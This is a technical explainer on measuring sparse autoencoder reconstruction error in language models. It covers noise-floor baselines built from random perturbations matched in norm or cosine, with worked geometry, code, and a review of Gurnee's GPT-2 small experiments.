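# Noise Floors and Random-Perturbation Baselines for Sparse Autoencoder Reconstruction Error in Language Models

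## What reconstruction error is and why its size needs a comparison

Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network, to study what a language model computes. The SAE takes a vector from inside the model, which is hard to interpret directly, and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts. The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and the difference is called the reconstruction error. When researchers replace the original with the rebuilt vector in the running model, this error changes the model's predictions.

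To judge whether such a change is large, researchers can compare it with the change caused by random noise of the same size as the SAE error. An early comparison in OpenAI's GPT-2 small found that SAE errors did far more harm than the noise. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, then used noise that more closely resembles real activations, and much of the gap disappeared, though the reduction varied by layer.

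### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, predicts a probability for every possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, called the embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total that starts as the embedding. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Its value at one position, here written x, is an activation. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

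All layers pass information through this stream, so replacing x partway through the model replaces everything the earlier layers computed at that position. The individual coordinates of x have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that connect to it, would not change the model's behavior. If the stream has meaningful units, they are more likely to be directions than coordinates, and an SAE is a method for finding candidate directions.

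### What a sparse autoencoder does

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, start from the assumption that an activation is approximately a weighted sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each d_i is a direction of length one, f_i(x) is how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant offset. The dictionary usually holds many more directions than x has dimensions, on the hypothesis that models store more concepts than they have dimensions and that this works because few concepts are present at once. For a layer with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 16 million directions for GPT-4.

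An encoder computes the strengths and a decoder adds up the directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, give the basic version, which in the notation used here is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{SAE}(x) = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions. Training minimizes a loss with two terms. The first is the squared length of the error. The second is the sum of the directions' strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. L0, the average number of directions active on a token, measures sparsity.

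As a side effect, the sparsity penalty lowers every strength, including those of directions that belong in the sum, so reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activation. This is called shrinkage. Gao and colleagues avoid the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest strengths and zeroes the rest, so that L0 equals k. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) instead uses JumpReLU, which zeroes every strength below a learned threshold, and penalises the number of active directions rather than the sum of their strengths.

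None of these losses includes the language model's output, so training penalizes two errors of the same length equally, even if one badly disrupts the next prediction and the other has no effect. Bricken and colleagues note that leaving the output out has the advantage of keeping the effect on the model available as an independent check on the dictionary. Such a check is necessary because low error at low L0 proves little by itself. As both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues observe, an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1 by giving every possible activation its own direction, but we would learn nothing from it.

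### How large the error is

The reconstruction error is the vector

$$e = \mathrm{SAE}(x) - x$$

and its length, the error norm ε, is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Some works use the opposite sign, among them Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. The length is the same either way, but anyone who extends the error direction beyond SAE(x) has to start from the right sign.

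ε means little in raw units because the typical length of an activation can differ by orders of magnitude between places in the same model. Distances between real activations give a sense of scale. At the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Lee and Heimersheim measured a mean distance of 81.59 between two activations, so an error norm of 20 there would be about a quarter of the typical distance between the activations of two unrelated tokens.

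Cosine similarity compares directions and ignores length:

$$\cos(x, \mathrm{SAE}(x)) = \frac{x \cdot \mathrm{SAE}(x)}{\|x\|\,\|\mathrm{SAE}(x)\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A reconstruction that points the same way as x but is 10% shorter has a cosine similarity of 1, even though its error norm is 10% of the length of x. Two perturbations can therefore match in cosine similarity but differ in error norm, or the reverse.

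The figure that most SAE papers report is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), an average over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here x̄ is the mean activation. An SAE that always returned the mean would score 1, and a perfect SAE would score 0. This score can hide large errors when one direction accounts for most of the variance in the denominator. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studies models in which a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens, so that a single direction carries up to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well gets an excellent score even if it reconstructs the others poorly. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction,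 so the overall FVU understated the error there by a factor of about 890.

### What the error does to the predictions

Researchers measure the effect of an error by running the model up to the chosen layer, replacing x with SAE(x), and letting the remaining layers run as usual. They can make this substitution at a single position or, as Lee and Heimersheim did, at every position in the text. They then compare the new next-token probabilities with the old ones.

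The KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities lie from the original ones. If p is the original probability of a token and q its probability after the substitution,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{original}, \text{substituted}) = \sum_{\text{tokens}} p \,\ln\frac{p}{q}$$

It is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise. The order of its two arguments matters, and the works discussed here put the original first.

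The other common measure is the increase in cross-entropy, the loss that language models are trained to minimize. For a single token, cross-entropy is −ln of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the increase measures how much worse the model has become at predicting real text. Lieberum and colleagues call this increase "delta LM loss", Gao and colleagues call it "delta cross-entropy", and Delisle and Tan call it "splice cost". Many papers rescale it into a "loss recovered" score.

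The two measures can disagree. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, and the text continues with "cat".

| Next token | Original probability | After substitution |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| dog | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| fox | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69 before and after, so the increase in cross-entropy is zero. The KL divergence is 0.4 ln 4 − 0.1 ln 4 ≈ 0.42, because the substitution has swapped the probabilities of the model's second and third choices. If the text had continued with "dog", the loss would have risen by 1.39. If it had continued with "fox", the loss would have fallen by 1.39, and the damaged model would have looked better than the original. If the next token is "dog" 40% of the time and "fox" 10% of the time, as the original model predicts, these changes average out to 0.42, which equals the KL divergence. Real text does not follow the model's predictions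 exactly, so the average change in loss can differ from the KL divergence. KL divergence is the more direct measure of whether a reconstruction preserves what the model does, because it includes every token's probability and does not depend on which token came next.

The size of the error is a poor guide to either measure. Lieberum and colleagues, who trained more than 400 SAEs across Google's Gemma 2 models, found roughly the same FVU whether an SAE rebuilt the residual stream or only the output of one attention or MLP part, but the increase in loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern in Gemma 3 models in *Gemma Scope 2*. Lieberum and colleagues conjecture that a single part contributes only a small share of the stream, so even a large relative error in it is a small error in the total. If so, the difference in loss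 would come from the length of the errors, and comparing errors of equal length in the stream would remove it.

Errors of the same size can still raise a model's loss by different amounts. Gao and colleagues found that, with L0 fixed at 128, TopK SAEs raised the loss of GPT-2 small less than other types of SAE with the same mean squared error. Something besides the average size of the error must explain this, presumably its direction or how it is distributed across tokens.

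### The noise floor

Suppose substituting an SAE's reconstructions into a model produces a mean KL divergence of 0.2. The altered model then gives tokens drawn from the original model's predictions about 18% less probability, on (geometric) average. The SAE may have lost something the model uses, such as whether the sentence is in the past tense. Or the model may respond this way to any disturbance of the same length as the SAE's error, with the error's content mattering little. A divergence of 0.2 is consistent with both explanations, but the first calls for a dictionary that captures the missing information, while the second calls for a smaller error of any kind.

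The noise floor separates the effect of the error's size from the effect of its direction. For each token, one draws a random vector of length ε, the same length as the SAE's error on that token, adds it to x, runs the rest of the model and records the KL divergence. The noise floor is the average over many tokens, and one can compute it for the increase in loss in the same way. Dividing the SAE's mean KL divergence by the floor gives the KL ratio. Suppose the SAE's mean KL divergence is 0.2. If the floor is 0.19, the ratio is about 1, and the SAE's error changes the output no more than random noise of the same size. If the floor is 0.05, the ratio is 4, and most of the divergence is due to the error's direction.

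Knowing ε alone is not enough to calculate the floor. Experiments in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) show that models barely respond to small perturbations of a real activation, and that this tolerance is greater in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim found that the KL divergence typically stays flat as a perturbation grows and then begins to climb. Doubling the length of the noise may therefore change the KL divergence very little or a lot, so the noise has to match the SAE's error norm. The floor also depends on the distribution from which the noise's direction is drawn, because the model's tolerance varies with direction.

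"Floor" is a slightly misleading word, because an SAE can fall below it. An SAE whose errors fell mostly in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions would have a ratio under 1. A ratio of 1 also doesn't make an SAE good. If ε is large, noise of that length may ruin the predictions, and a ratio of 1 means the SAE does equal damage.

Similar controls are familiar from a common experiment in which researchers change the strength of one dictionary direction and observe how the output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, points out that replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction mixes the effect of the edit with that of the reconstruction error. It suggests adding the error back in, and lists edits of matched magnitude among the further controls. The noise floor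 applies the same idea of matching magnitudes to the error itself. How much the error matters in practice is still unsettled. McDougall and colleagues list it among the open problems for their SAEs, and they see no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality.

### Two meanings of "systematic"

Researchers who compare SAE errors with noise often draw conclusions about whether the errors are systematic. "Systematic" has two meanings here, and evidence that the errors are systematic in one sense is not evidence that they are systematic in the other.

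In the first sense, an error is systematic if it harms the model more than noise of the same size. Whether it does depends on how the layers after the substitution respond, and the KL ratio tests this. The result can change with the kind of noise.

The second meaning is that a simple rule can predict the error from the input x, such as a linear map fitted on some activations and tested on others. The rule has to be simple for this claim to be informative, because an SAE is a fixed function and x always determines the error completely. Engels and colleagues found that such linear maps predict a large part of the error. Their test needs only x and SAE(x), so it doesn't require running the rest of the language model.

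If an SAE returned every activation 5% too short, its errors would be perfectly predictable but might do very little harm, since transformers rescale the residual stream before passing it to each layer. Other errors could follow no linear rule yet consistently fall along directions to which later layers are sensitive. These would look like noise to anyone who examined only the activations, but their KL ratio would still be well above 1.

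## Building a random perturbation with the same norm or cosine similarity

An SAE's reconstruction points in a slightly different direction from the original activation x and is usually shorter. Noise can match the reconstruction's distance from x, its angle to x, or both. *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* (Gurnee, 2024), an early comparison in GPT-2 small, tested several of these options, along with two controls for changes in length.

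All of the constructions need only x and SAE(x), so one example can show how they differ. Suppose that on some token x has length 100, SAE(x) has length 90, and their cosine similarity is 0.9, which means an angle θ of 25.8° between them. The law of cosines gives the error norm:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|\mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2 - 2\,\|x\|\,\|\mathrm{SAE}(x)\|\cos\theta = 10{,}000 + 8{,}100 - 16{,}200 = 1{,}900$$

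so ε ≈ 43.6. The choice of 100 is arbitrary, because multiplying every length by the same factor leaves the angles alone. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, give about 56 as the typical length of an activation at the input to layer 1 of GPT-2 small. With the same proportions, ε there would be 24.4.

### The error along x and across x

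Let x̂ be x divided by its length. Any vector splits into a multiple of x̂ and a remainder perpendicular to it. For SAE(x), the part along x is 90 × 0.9 = 81, and the part across x is 90 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 39.2. The activation itself has 100 along and nothing across, so the error is

$$e = -19\,\hat{x} + 39.2\,w$$

where w is some direction of length one, perpendicular to x. (As a check, 19² + 39.2² ≈ 1,900.)

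The minus sign means that the error points partly backward, toward the origin. Shortening x to a length of 90 contributes 10 of the 19 units in the backward part. Turning the shortened vector by 25.8° contributes the other 9, because it reduces the component along x from 90 to 81.

### Equal distance

The simplest baseline, which Gurnee calls ε-random, draws a vector g of independent Gaussian numbers, one per dimension, and moves from x by ε in the direction of g:

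$$x_{\text{dist}} = x + \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|}$$

In Lee and Heimersheim's notation, where every perturbation is written as x + αd and d has length one, this is the case where α = ε and d is an isotropic random direction. A Gaussian vector with independent coordinates of equal variance is equally likely to point in any direction, and rescaling it changes only its length.

It is easy to forget to divide by the length of g, but without this step the noise would be about 28 times too long in GPT-2 small. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and a Gaussian vector with unit variance in each dimension has a length close to √768 ≈ 27.7. The lengths of such vectors hardly vary in high dimensions, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains, so dividing by √768 would also come within a few percent of the right answer. Dividing by the actual length makes the match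 exact with no extra effort.

In the example, the noise is almost perpendicular to x, for reasons given below. By Pythagoras, the new vector has length √(100² + 43.6²) ≈ 109, and its cosine similarity to x is 100/109 ≈ 0.917. It is exactly as far from x as SAE(x) is, but it is longer than x, while SAE(x) is shorter, and its angle to x is 23.6° instead of 25.8°.

### Equal cosine similarity

To fix the angle instead, one first makes the random direction perpendicular to x by subtracting its component along x, and then mixes the two in the proportions that the SAE's angle requires:

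$$u = \frac{g - (g\cdot\hat{x})\,\hat{x}}{\|g - (g\cdot\hat{x})\,\hat{x}\|}, \qquad x_{\text{cos}} = r\,(\cos\theta\;\hat{x} + \sin\theta\; u)$$

The length r is a free choice, and Gurnee used both the norm of x and the norm of SAE(x).

With r equal to the norm of SAE(x), the new vector is 81 along x and 39.2 across it, and its distance from x is 43.6. By the law of cosines, the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them determine the distance between them, so this version, which matches the reconstruction's length and angle to x, also matches its error norm. It keeps the error's −19 along x and replaces only w, the direction of the part across x, with a random direction. If the SAE still does more harm than this baseline, the difference must come from the direction of w.

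When r equals the norm of x, the vector has a component of 90 along x and 43.6 perpendicular to it, and its distance from x rises to 44.7. This rotates the activation without changing its norm. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* uses the same formula but increases the angle step by step instead of taking it from an SAE. Its u can come from any candidate direction, and isotropic random directions are one of the controls.

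### Two controls for length

The remaining constructions contain no randomness. One keeps the direction of x and gives it the SAE's length:

$$x_{\text{short}} = \frac{\|\mathrm{SAE}(x)\|}{\|x\|}\,x$$

Any change in the model's predictions after this substitution comes from the loss of length alone. In the example, the substitution moves the activation by 10 without changing its direction. Gurnee found that it had almost no effect.

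The other control keeps the SAE's direction and restores the original length:

$$x_{\text{restored}} = \frac{\|x\|}{\|\mathrm{SAE}(x)\|}\,\mathrm{SAE}(x)$$

Rescaling the reconstruction to the norm of x leaves only the SAE's change of direction. If the damage were due to reconstructions being too short, rescaling would remove it. But the rescaled vector is 44.7 away from x, while the unscaled reconstruction is 43.6 away, so comparing the rescaled vector with noise of length 43.6 would put the SAE at a small disadvantage. The right baseline is the equal-cosine vector at the norm of x, which is also 44.7 away.

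In code, for one token, with `s` standing for SAE(x) and `d` for the number of dimensions:

```
nx, ns = norm(x), norm(s)
xhat   = x / nx
eps    = norm(s - x)
c      = dot(x, s) / (nx * ns)

g = randn(d)
equal_distance = x + eps * g / norm(g)

h = g - dot(g, xhat) * xhat
u = h / norm(h)
turned = c * xhat + sqrt(max(0, 1 - c*c)) * u
equal_cosine_x_norm   = nx * turned
equal_cosine_sae_norm = ns * turned

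x_short      = ns * xhat
sae_restored = nx * s / ns
```

Every token needs its own ε, its own angle and a fresh g. Using the same g for all the random constructions on a given token makes differences between them easier to see, because they share most of their random variation. The `max` guards against rounding errors that could push the cosine slightly above 1 when a reconstruction is nearly perfect.

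| Substituted vector | Norm | Cosine with x | Distance from x | Error along x | Error across x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE(x) | 90 | 0.900 | 43.6 | −19 | 39.2 |
| Equal distance | about 109 | about 0.917 | 43.6 | about 0 | about 43.6 |
| Equal cosine, norm of SAE(x) | 90 | 0.900 | 43.6 | −19 | 39.2 |
| Equal cosine, norm of x | 100 | 0.900 | 44.7 | −10 | 43.6 |
| x at the SAE's norm | 90 | 1.000 | 10.0 | −10 | 0 |
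| SAE(x) at the norm of x | 100 | 0.900 | 44.7 | −10 | 43.6 |

### Why reconstructions come out short

It may seem odd that giving a reconstruction its proper length makes it worse. Suppose an SAE has settled on a direction at angle θ from x and can still choose the length r. Its squared error is

$$\|x\|^2 + r^2 - 2r\|x\|\cos\theta = \|x\|^2\sin^2\theta + (r - \|x\|\cos\theta)^2$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on r, and the second is zero when r = |x| cos θ, so that length minimizes the distance. It is shorter than |x| unless θ = 0. In the example, the best length is 100 × 0.9 = 90, which is the length of SAE(x). A length of 80 or 100 would raise the distance to 44.7.

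Training on squared error therefore favors short reconstructions even without a sparsity penalty. An SAE with a TopK rule, which has no such penalty, should still return vectors shorter than its inputs as long as its directions are imperfect. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, separate this unavoidable shortening from the kind that the penalty causes. They ask by what factor one should divide all of an SAE's reconstructions to minimize the squared error, and call the answer γ:

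$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathrm{SAE}(x)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{SAE}(x)\cdot x]}$$

A γ of 1 means that rescaling all the reconstructions by the same factor would not reduce the error, and a γ below 1 means that the reconstructions are too short. For the example token taken alone, γ is 8,100/8,100 = 1, even though the reconstruction is 10% shorter than the original. Shortening the reconstruction to a length of 80 would lower γ to 0.89. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that γ was below 1 for SAEs trained with the usual penalty on the sum of strengths, and that it fell further as the penalty grew. Their own design, which applies the penalty only to the decision about which directions are active, had a γ of about 1.

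The ratio of reconstructed to original length reflects both the shrinkage caused by the sparsity penalty and errors of direction. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) measured this ratio in Pythia-70m, a small language model with six layers. Reconstructions averaged between 84% and 89% of the original length in layers 1 to 5, and more than 99% in layer 6. After they trained the decoder and a scaling factor for each direction further without the penalty, the averages in the first five layers rose to between 92% and 98%. They suggest that the remaining gap may come from features missing in the encoder and other errors that the decoder can't repair. This fits the geometry, because the best length stays below 100% when errors of direction remain.

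The penalty can also change a reconstruction's direction, which the length controls don't correct. In the loss used here, a direction with true strength a is best represented by a strength of a − λ/2, if it doesn't interfere with others. Every active direction loses the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share. For example, if two perpendicular directions have strengths 10 and 2, and λ/2 is 1, the strengths become 9 and 1, and their sum turns by 5°. Rescaling the result restores its length but not its direction. A commenter on Gurnee's post similarly objected that restoring the norm is close to correcting shrinkage by further training, but not quite the same. The difference can matter. By training only a separate scaling factor for each direction and a constant offset, Wright and Sharkey recovered about 16% of the perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) that the SAEs had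 added. A finding that the length controls explain little would therefore rule out the loss of length as a major cause, but not the sparsity penalty as a whole.

The same geometry means that an SAE whose reconstruction has the best length turns the activation slightly more than equal-distance noise does. The SAE's error is perpendicular to the reconstruction and turns x by 25.8°, the most that any perturbation of length 43.6 can. Noise perpendicular to x has a larger part across x, but it leaves the part along x at 100, while the SAE reduces it to 81. This may also help explain why, in Lee and Heimersheim's experiments, directions that contain a negative copy of x changed the predictions more than directions that don't.

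### Why random directions are nearly perpendicular to x

In three dimensions a random direction often points roughly toward or away from a given vector. In 768 dimensions this almost never happens. The squared coordinates of a random direction of length one add up to 1, and none of them is special, so each averages 1/768. Since an isotropic distribution looks the same after any rotation, we can turn the axes until x lies along the first one. The cosine similarity between the random direction and x is then just the first coordinate. It averages zero, and its typical size is

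$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.036$$

which corresponds to about 2° on either side of a right angle. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the same calculation for vectors with 384 dimensions, where the spread is 0.051, or 2.9°. With 4,096 dimensions it would be 0.016.

Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact distribution. In d dimensions, the probability density of the angle φ between two random directions is proportional to

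$$(\sin\varphi)^{d-2}$$

In two dimensions the exponent is zero, so all angles are equally likely. In 768 dimensions it is 766, and the density at 80° is more than 100,000 times lower than at 90°.

In the example, the component of equal-distance noise along x is therefore only about 1.6 in either direction (43.6 × 0.036), which changes the new vector's length of 109 by about 1.4. The SAE's error has a component of −19 along x, so its cosine similarity with x is −0.436, twelve times the typical spread. Fewer than one random direction in 10³⁰ would point that far opposite x. No realistic number of samples from the equal-distance baseline will include a vector with the reconstruction's length and angle, so matching them requires building them in, as the equal-cosine construction does.

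Random noise is also nearly perpendicular to any other direction fixed in advance, including those that later layers use. One comment under Gurnee's post suggests that this could make it unusually harmless. On this view, later layers compute with the dot products between the stream and many particular directions, and small changes in these values have no effect. Noise of length 43.6 typically changes each value by about 1.6, whereas an error of the same length along one of these directions would change its value by the full 43.6. Even among 24,576 independent directions, 32 for each dimension, the one best aligned with the noise would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15 to it, so its value would change by only 6 or 7. This is a reason to doubt that isotropic noise is a fair comparison, and it motivates baselines that follow the spread of real activations.

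### What layer normalisation does to changes of length

The isotropic baselines differ from one another mainly in how far they move x along its own direction: by nothing, by −10 or by −19. Most transformers cancel much of this difference, because each attention and MLP part reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the original version of the operation. Applied to an activation, it is

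$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \mathrm{gain}\odot\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \mathrm{bias}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of x, the gain and bias are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If x becomes 0.9x, then μ and σ also shrink by a factor of 0.9, and the result is the same as before. In practice a small constant in σ prevents division by zero, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, so the cancellation is not quite exact, but for activations of ordinary size the difference is negligible. Many newer models use a variant that divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and doesn't subtract the mean. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that this variant ignores changes of scale too.

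Changing an activation's length still has some effect, because the stream carries the unnormalised vector forward. Suppose the next layer adds a vector of length 30, perpendicular to x. Because of layer normalisation, the layer adds the same vector whether the activation has length 100 or 90, but the sum points 16.7° away from x in the first case and 18.4° in the second. Shortening an activation by 10% therefore gives slightly more weight to everything that later layers write. The 1.7° difference is small next to the 25.8° by which the SAE turns the activation, so it makes sense that Gurnee's length control had so little effect.

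The argument depends on the model having normalisation layers. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) describe these layers as an essential component of virtually all transformer-based large language models, but they also removed them from GPT-2 models up to the largest, GPT-2 XL. In a model without them, the next layer would receive the shortened vector as it is, and the length controls could matter much more.

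Once changes of length are removed, only the angle matters. The equal-cosine vectors are turned by 25.8° and the equal-distance vector by 23.6°, all toward random directions, so their effects on the predictions should be similar. The angles differ more as errors grow. For an SAE whose reconstructions have the length that minimizes error, the sine of the angle is ε/|x|, while for equal-distance noise the tangent is ε/|x|. When the error norm is 20% of the activation's length, the angles are 11.5° and 11.3°, and the choice of baseline hardly matters. At 80% they are 53° and 39°, and an SAE could look worse than equal-distance noise simply because it turns the activation further. For SAEs with errors that large, the equal-cosine vector with the same norm as SAE(x) is the safer isotropic baseline because it matches both the angle and the distance.

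## What the first comparison found in GPT-2 small

Comparing SAE errors with noise of the same length goes back to Wes Gurnee's forum post of 29 March 2024, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*. In the residual stream of GPT-2 small, Gurnee found KL ratios between 2.2 and 4.5 across layers, so the SAE errors always did more than twice as much damage as the noise. Gurnee concluded that SAEs make systematic errors, and that reducing the reconstruction error further might not make them more faithful to the model. The experiment tests only the first sense of "systematic", harm beyond what the error's size explains, because Gurnee did not try to predict the errors from x.

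### The main experiment

Gurnee used a public set of SAEs by Joseph Bloom. The accompanying page, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, describes twelve SAEs for the residual stream, each with about 25,000 dictionary directions (32 for each of the stream's 768 dimensions). They were trained on 300 million tokens of web text, with the usual penalty on the sum of the strengths. Gurnee ran GPT-2 small on 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens (about 2 million tokens) and replaced the activations of one layer at a time, at every position. Neuronpedia's entry for the layer 6 SAE, *6-RES-JB*, gives a context size of 128 tokens, the same as Gurnee's sequence length, so the gap at that layer is unlikely to come from positions that were new to the SAE.

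The mean KL divergences fell into three groups. The SAE reconstructions had the highest divergence, and rescaling them to the length of x raised it slightly, as expected, because rescaling moved them farther from x. Equal-distance noise and both versions of equal-cosine noise had much lower divergences, which were similar to each other. Shortening x to the length of SAE(x) without changing its direction left the KL divergence close to zero, so loss of length explains very little of the gap between the SAE reconstructions and the noise. The choice of isotropic baseline hardly matters for errors of this size, and Gurnee used equal-distance noise for most of the remaining tests.

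A few tokens with very high KL divergence can pull up the mean, so Gurnee also plotted histograms of the divergence over all tokens for each layer. The SAE's whole distribution lay above that of the noise, which rules out a handful of outliers as the cause. The SAE also raised the mean cross-entropy loss two to four times as much as the noise did.

The loss result partly addresses an objection in the post's comments. One reader doubted that an SAE should have to preserve every token's probability, since some differences between wrong tokens may be randomness that nobody needs to explain. But the reader granted that a substantial fall in the correct token's probability probably reflects behavior worth explaining. A rise in the loss means that falls in that probability outweigh gains, so the gap is not confined to changes among the wrong tokens.

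### Replacing a single token

The main experiment perturbed every position at once, which could have put the SAE at a disadvantage. Attention combines information from many positions, so noise drawn independently at each position partly cancels, but errors that point the same way at every position do not. If an attention head averaged 100 positions equally, independent noise of length ε at each one would shrink to about ε/10, while an error common to all of them would keep its full length. An SAE could then have a high KL ratio even if each of its errors alone did no more harm than noise.

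To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation only at token 32 and measured the KL divergence there and at the next 16 tokens, averaging over 16,000 sequences. All the substitutions now changed the model's output less, but the SAE's KL divergence at token 32 was still more than twice that of the noise at every layer. The same was true at token 33, except for substitutions at layer 11. This may be because layer 11 is the model's last (the count starts at 0), so only that layer's attention could carry the change to later tokens. The gap persisted at later tokens, though its size depended on how early in the model Gurnee made the substitution.

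Errors that build up across positions therefore can't be the main cause of the gap. They may still add to it, since the single-token ratio was above 2 while the ratios in the main experiment went up to 4.5.

### 500 random draws at one token

The histograms compare two large populations of KL divergences. They don't show how a particular reconstruction compares with noise at the same token, and very different patterns can produce the same average. A KL ratio of 3 could mean that every reconstruction does three times as much damage as noise. If noise did equal damage at every token, the same ratio could also mean that three quarters of the reconstructions do as much damage as noise and the rest do nine times as much.

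For several tokens, Gurnee drew 500 random vectors at the same distance from x as the SAE's reconstruction, and checked where the SAE's KL divergence fell among theirs. Each token was at position 48 of its sequence, and Gurnee replaced only that token's activation, at layer 6. Many reconstructions had a KL divergence near the average of the random draws, but many others were far above it.

This seems to conflict with the histograms, in which the whole distribution had shifted. The likely explanation is that the histograms come from runs with every position replaced. In such a run, bad reconstructions earlier in the sequence can still cause damage at a token whose own reconstruction is harmless.

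Gurnee gave the SAE's distance from the random average in standard deviations. That figure needs careful interpretation because KL divergence can't be negative and its distribution often has a long upper tail. The SAE's rank among the draws is easier to interpret. If its reconstruction were just another random draw, it would have about a 1 in 501 chance of producing a higher KL divergence than all 500 others.

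Another commenter asked whether the bad cases reflected systematic error or an unstable model. If the model were unstable in every direction at some token, the 500 random vectors would disturb it too, and the SAE's result wouldn't stand out. The model could still be unstable along a few particular directions, since isotropic draws in 768 dimensions would almost never point along them.

### Where the gap is large

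Gurnee then looked for token properties associated with a large KL gap, the difference between the KL divergence of the SAE's reconstruction and that of the noise. The gap varied with the token's position in the sequence and tended to be larger where the reconstruction had a lower cosine similarity to x. It correlated only weakly with the number of active dictionary directions, which is itself correlated with cosine similarity.

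The gap at one layer correlated most strongly with the gap at other layers. Where one layer's SAE did unusually badly, the SAEs of other layers tended to do badly too. Each layer has its own SAE, so an accident in the training of one of them would not produce this pattern. Gurnee inferred that some tokens are consistently harder for SAEs to represent faithfully.

Some predictions are probably easier to disturb than others, whatever the disturbance, and this may be a simpler explanation for part of the correlation. If both KL divergences double on such a token, the gap between them also doubles, although their ratio stays the same. The gap would then be large at several layers even if the SAEs represented the token no worse than usual. The same reasoning applies to cosine similarity, because larger errors come with larger noise, and both change the prediction more.

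Gurnee also listed the 20 tokens with the largest average gap at layer 6, among those that occurred at least five times. They followed no obvious pattern, and the gap varied a lot between occurrences of the same token, so Gurnee suspected that the failures depend on context. Many of the listed tokens looked rare, and a commenter suggested that the model might simply have learned little about them. Gurnee had first thought so too, but found that the correlation between a token's frequency and its gap was about zero. Rare tokens crowd both the top and the bottom of such a ranking because their averages are unreliable. Other things equal, an average over 5 occurrences has a standard error about 32 times as large as one over 5,000.

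### Attention outputs and later replications

Gurnee repeated the basic comparison with SAEs for the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads, probably those released with *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*. The KL ratios were much lower, between 0.9 and 1.7, so in at least one layer the SAE did slightly less harm than noise. Gurnee had expected a smaller gap because replacing the residual stream replaces everything the earlier layers have computed, whereas an attention output is only one contribution to it. This is a good reason to expect a lower KL divergence, but it is less clear why the ratio should also fall, since the noise has the same length as the smaller error.

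Changes in length also accounted for more of the damage at attention outputs, though the share varied by layer. A plausible reason is that layer normalisation cancels a change in the length of the whole stream. A shortened attention output, however, is added to the stream before the next normalisation, which changes the stream's direction.

In a partial replication posted in the comments, Logan Riggs tested SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs of the first two layers in GPT-2 small and Pythia-70m, using noise matched in cosine similarity instead of distance. The result was very different at the first attention layer of GPT-2 small, where the random perturbation apparently produced a KL divergence of about 2.6, against 0.46 for the SAE. The ratio of SAE to random KL divergence would be about 0.18.

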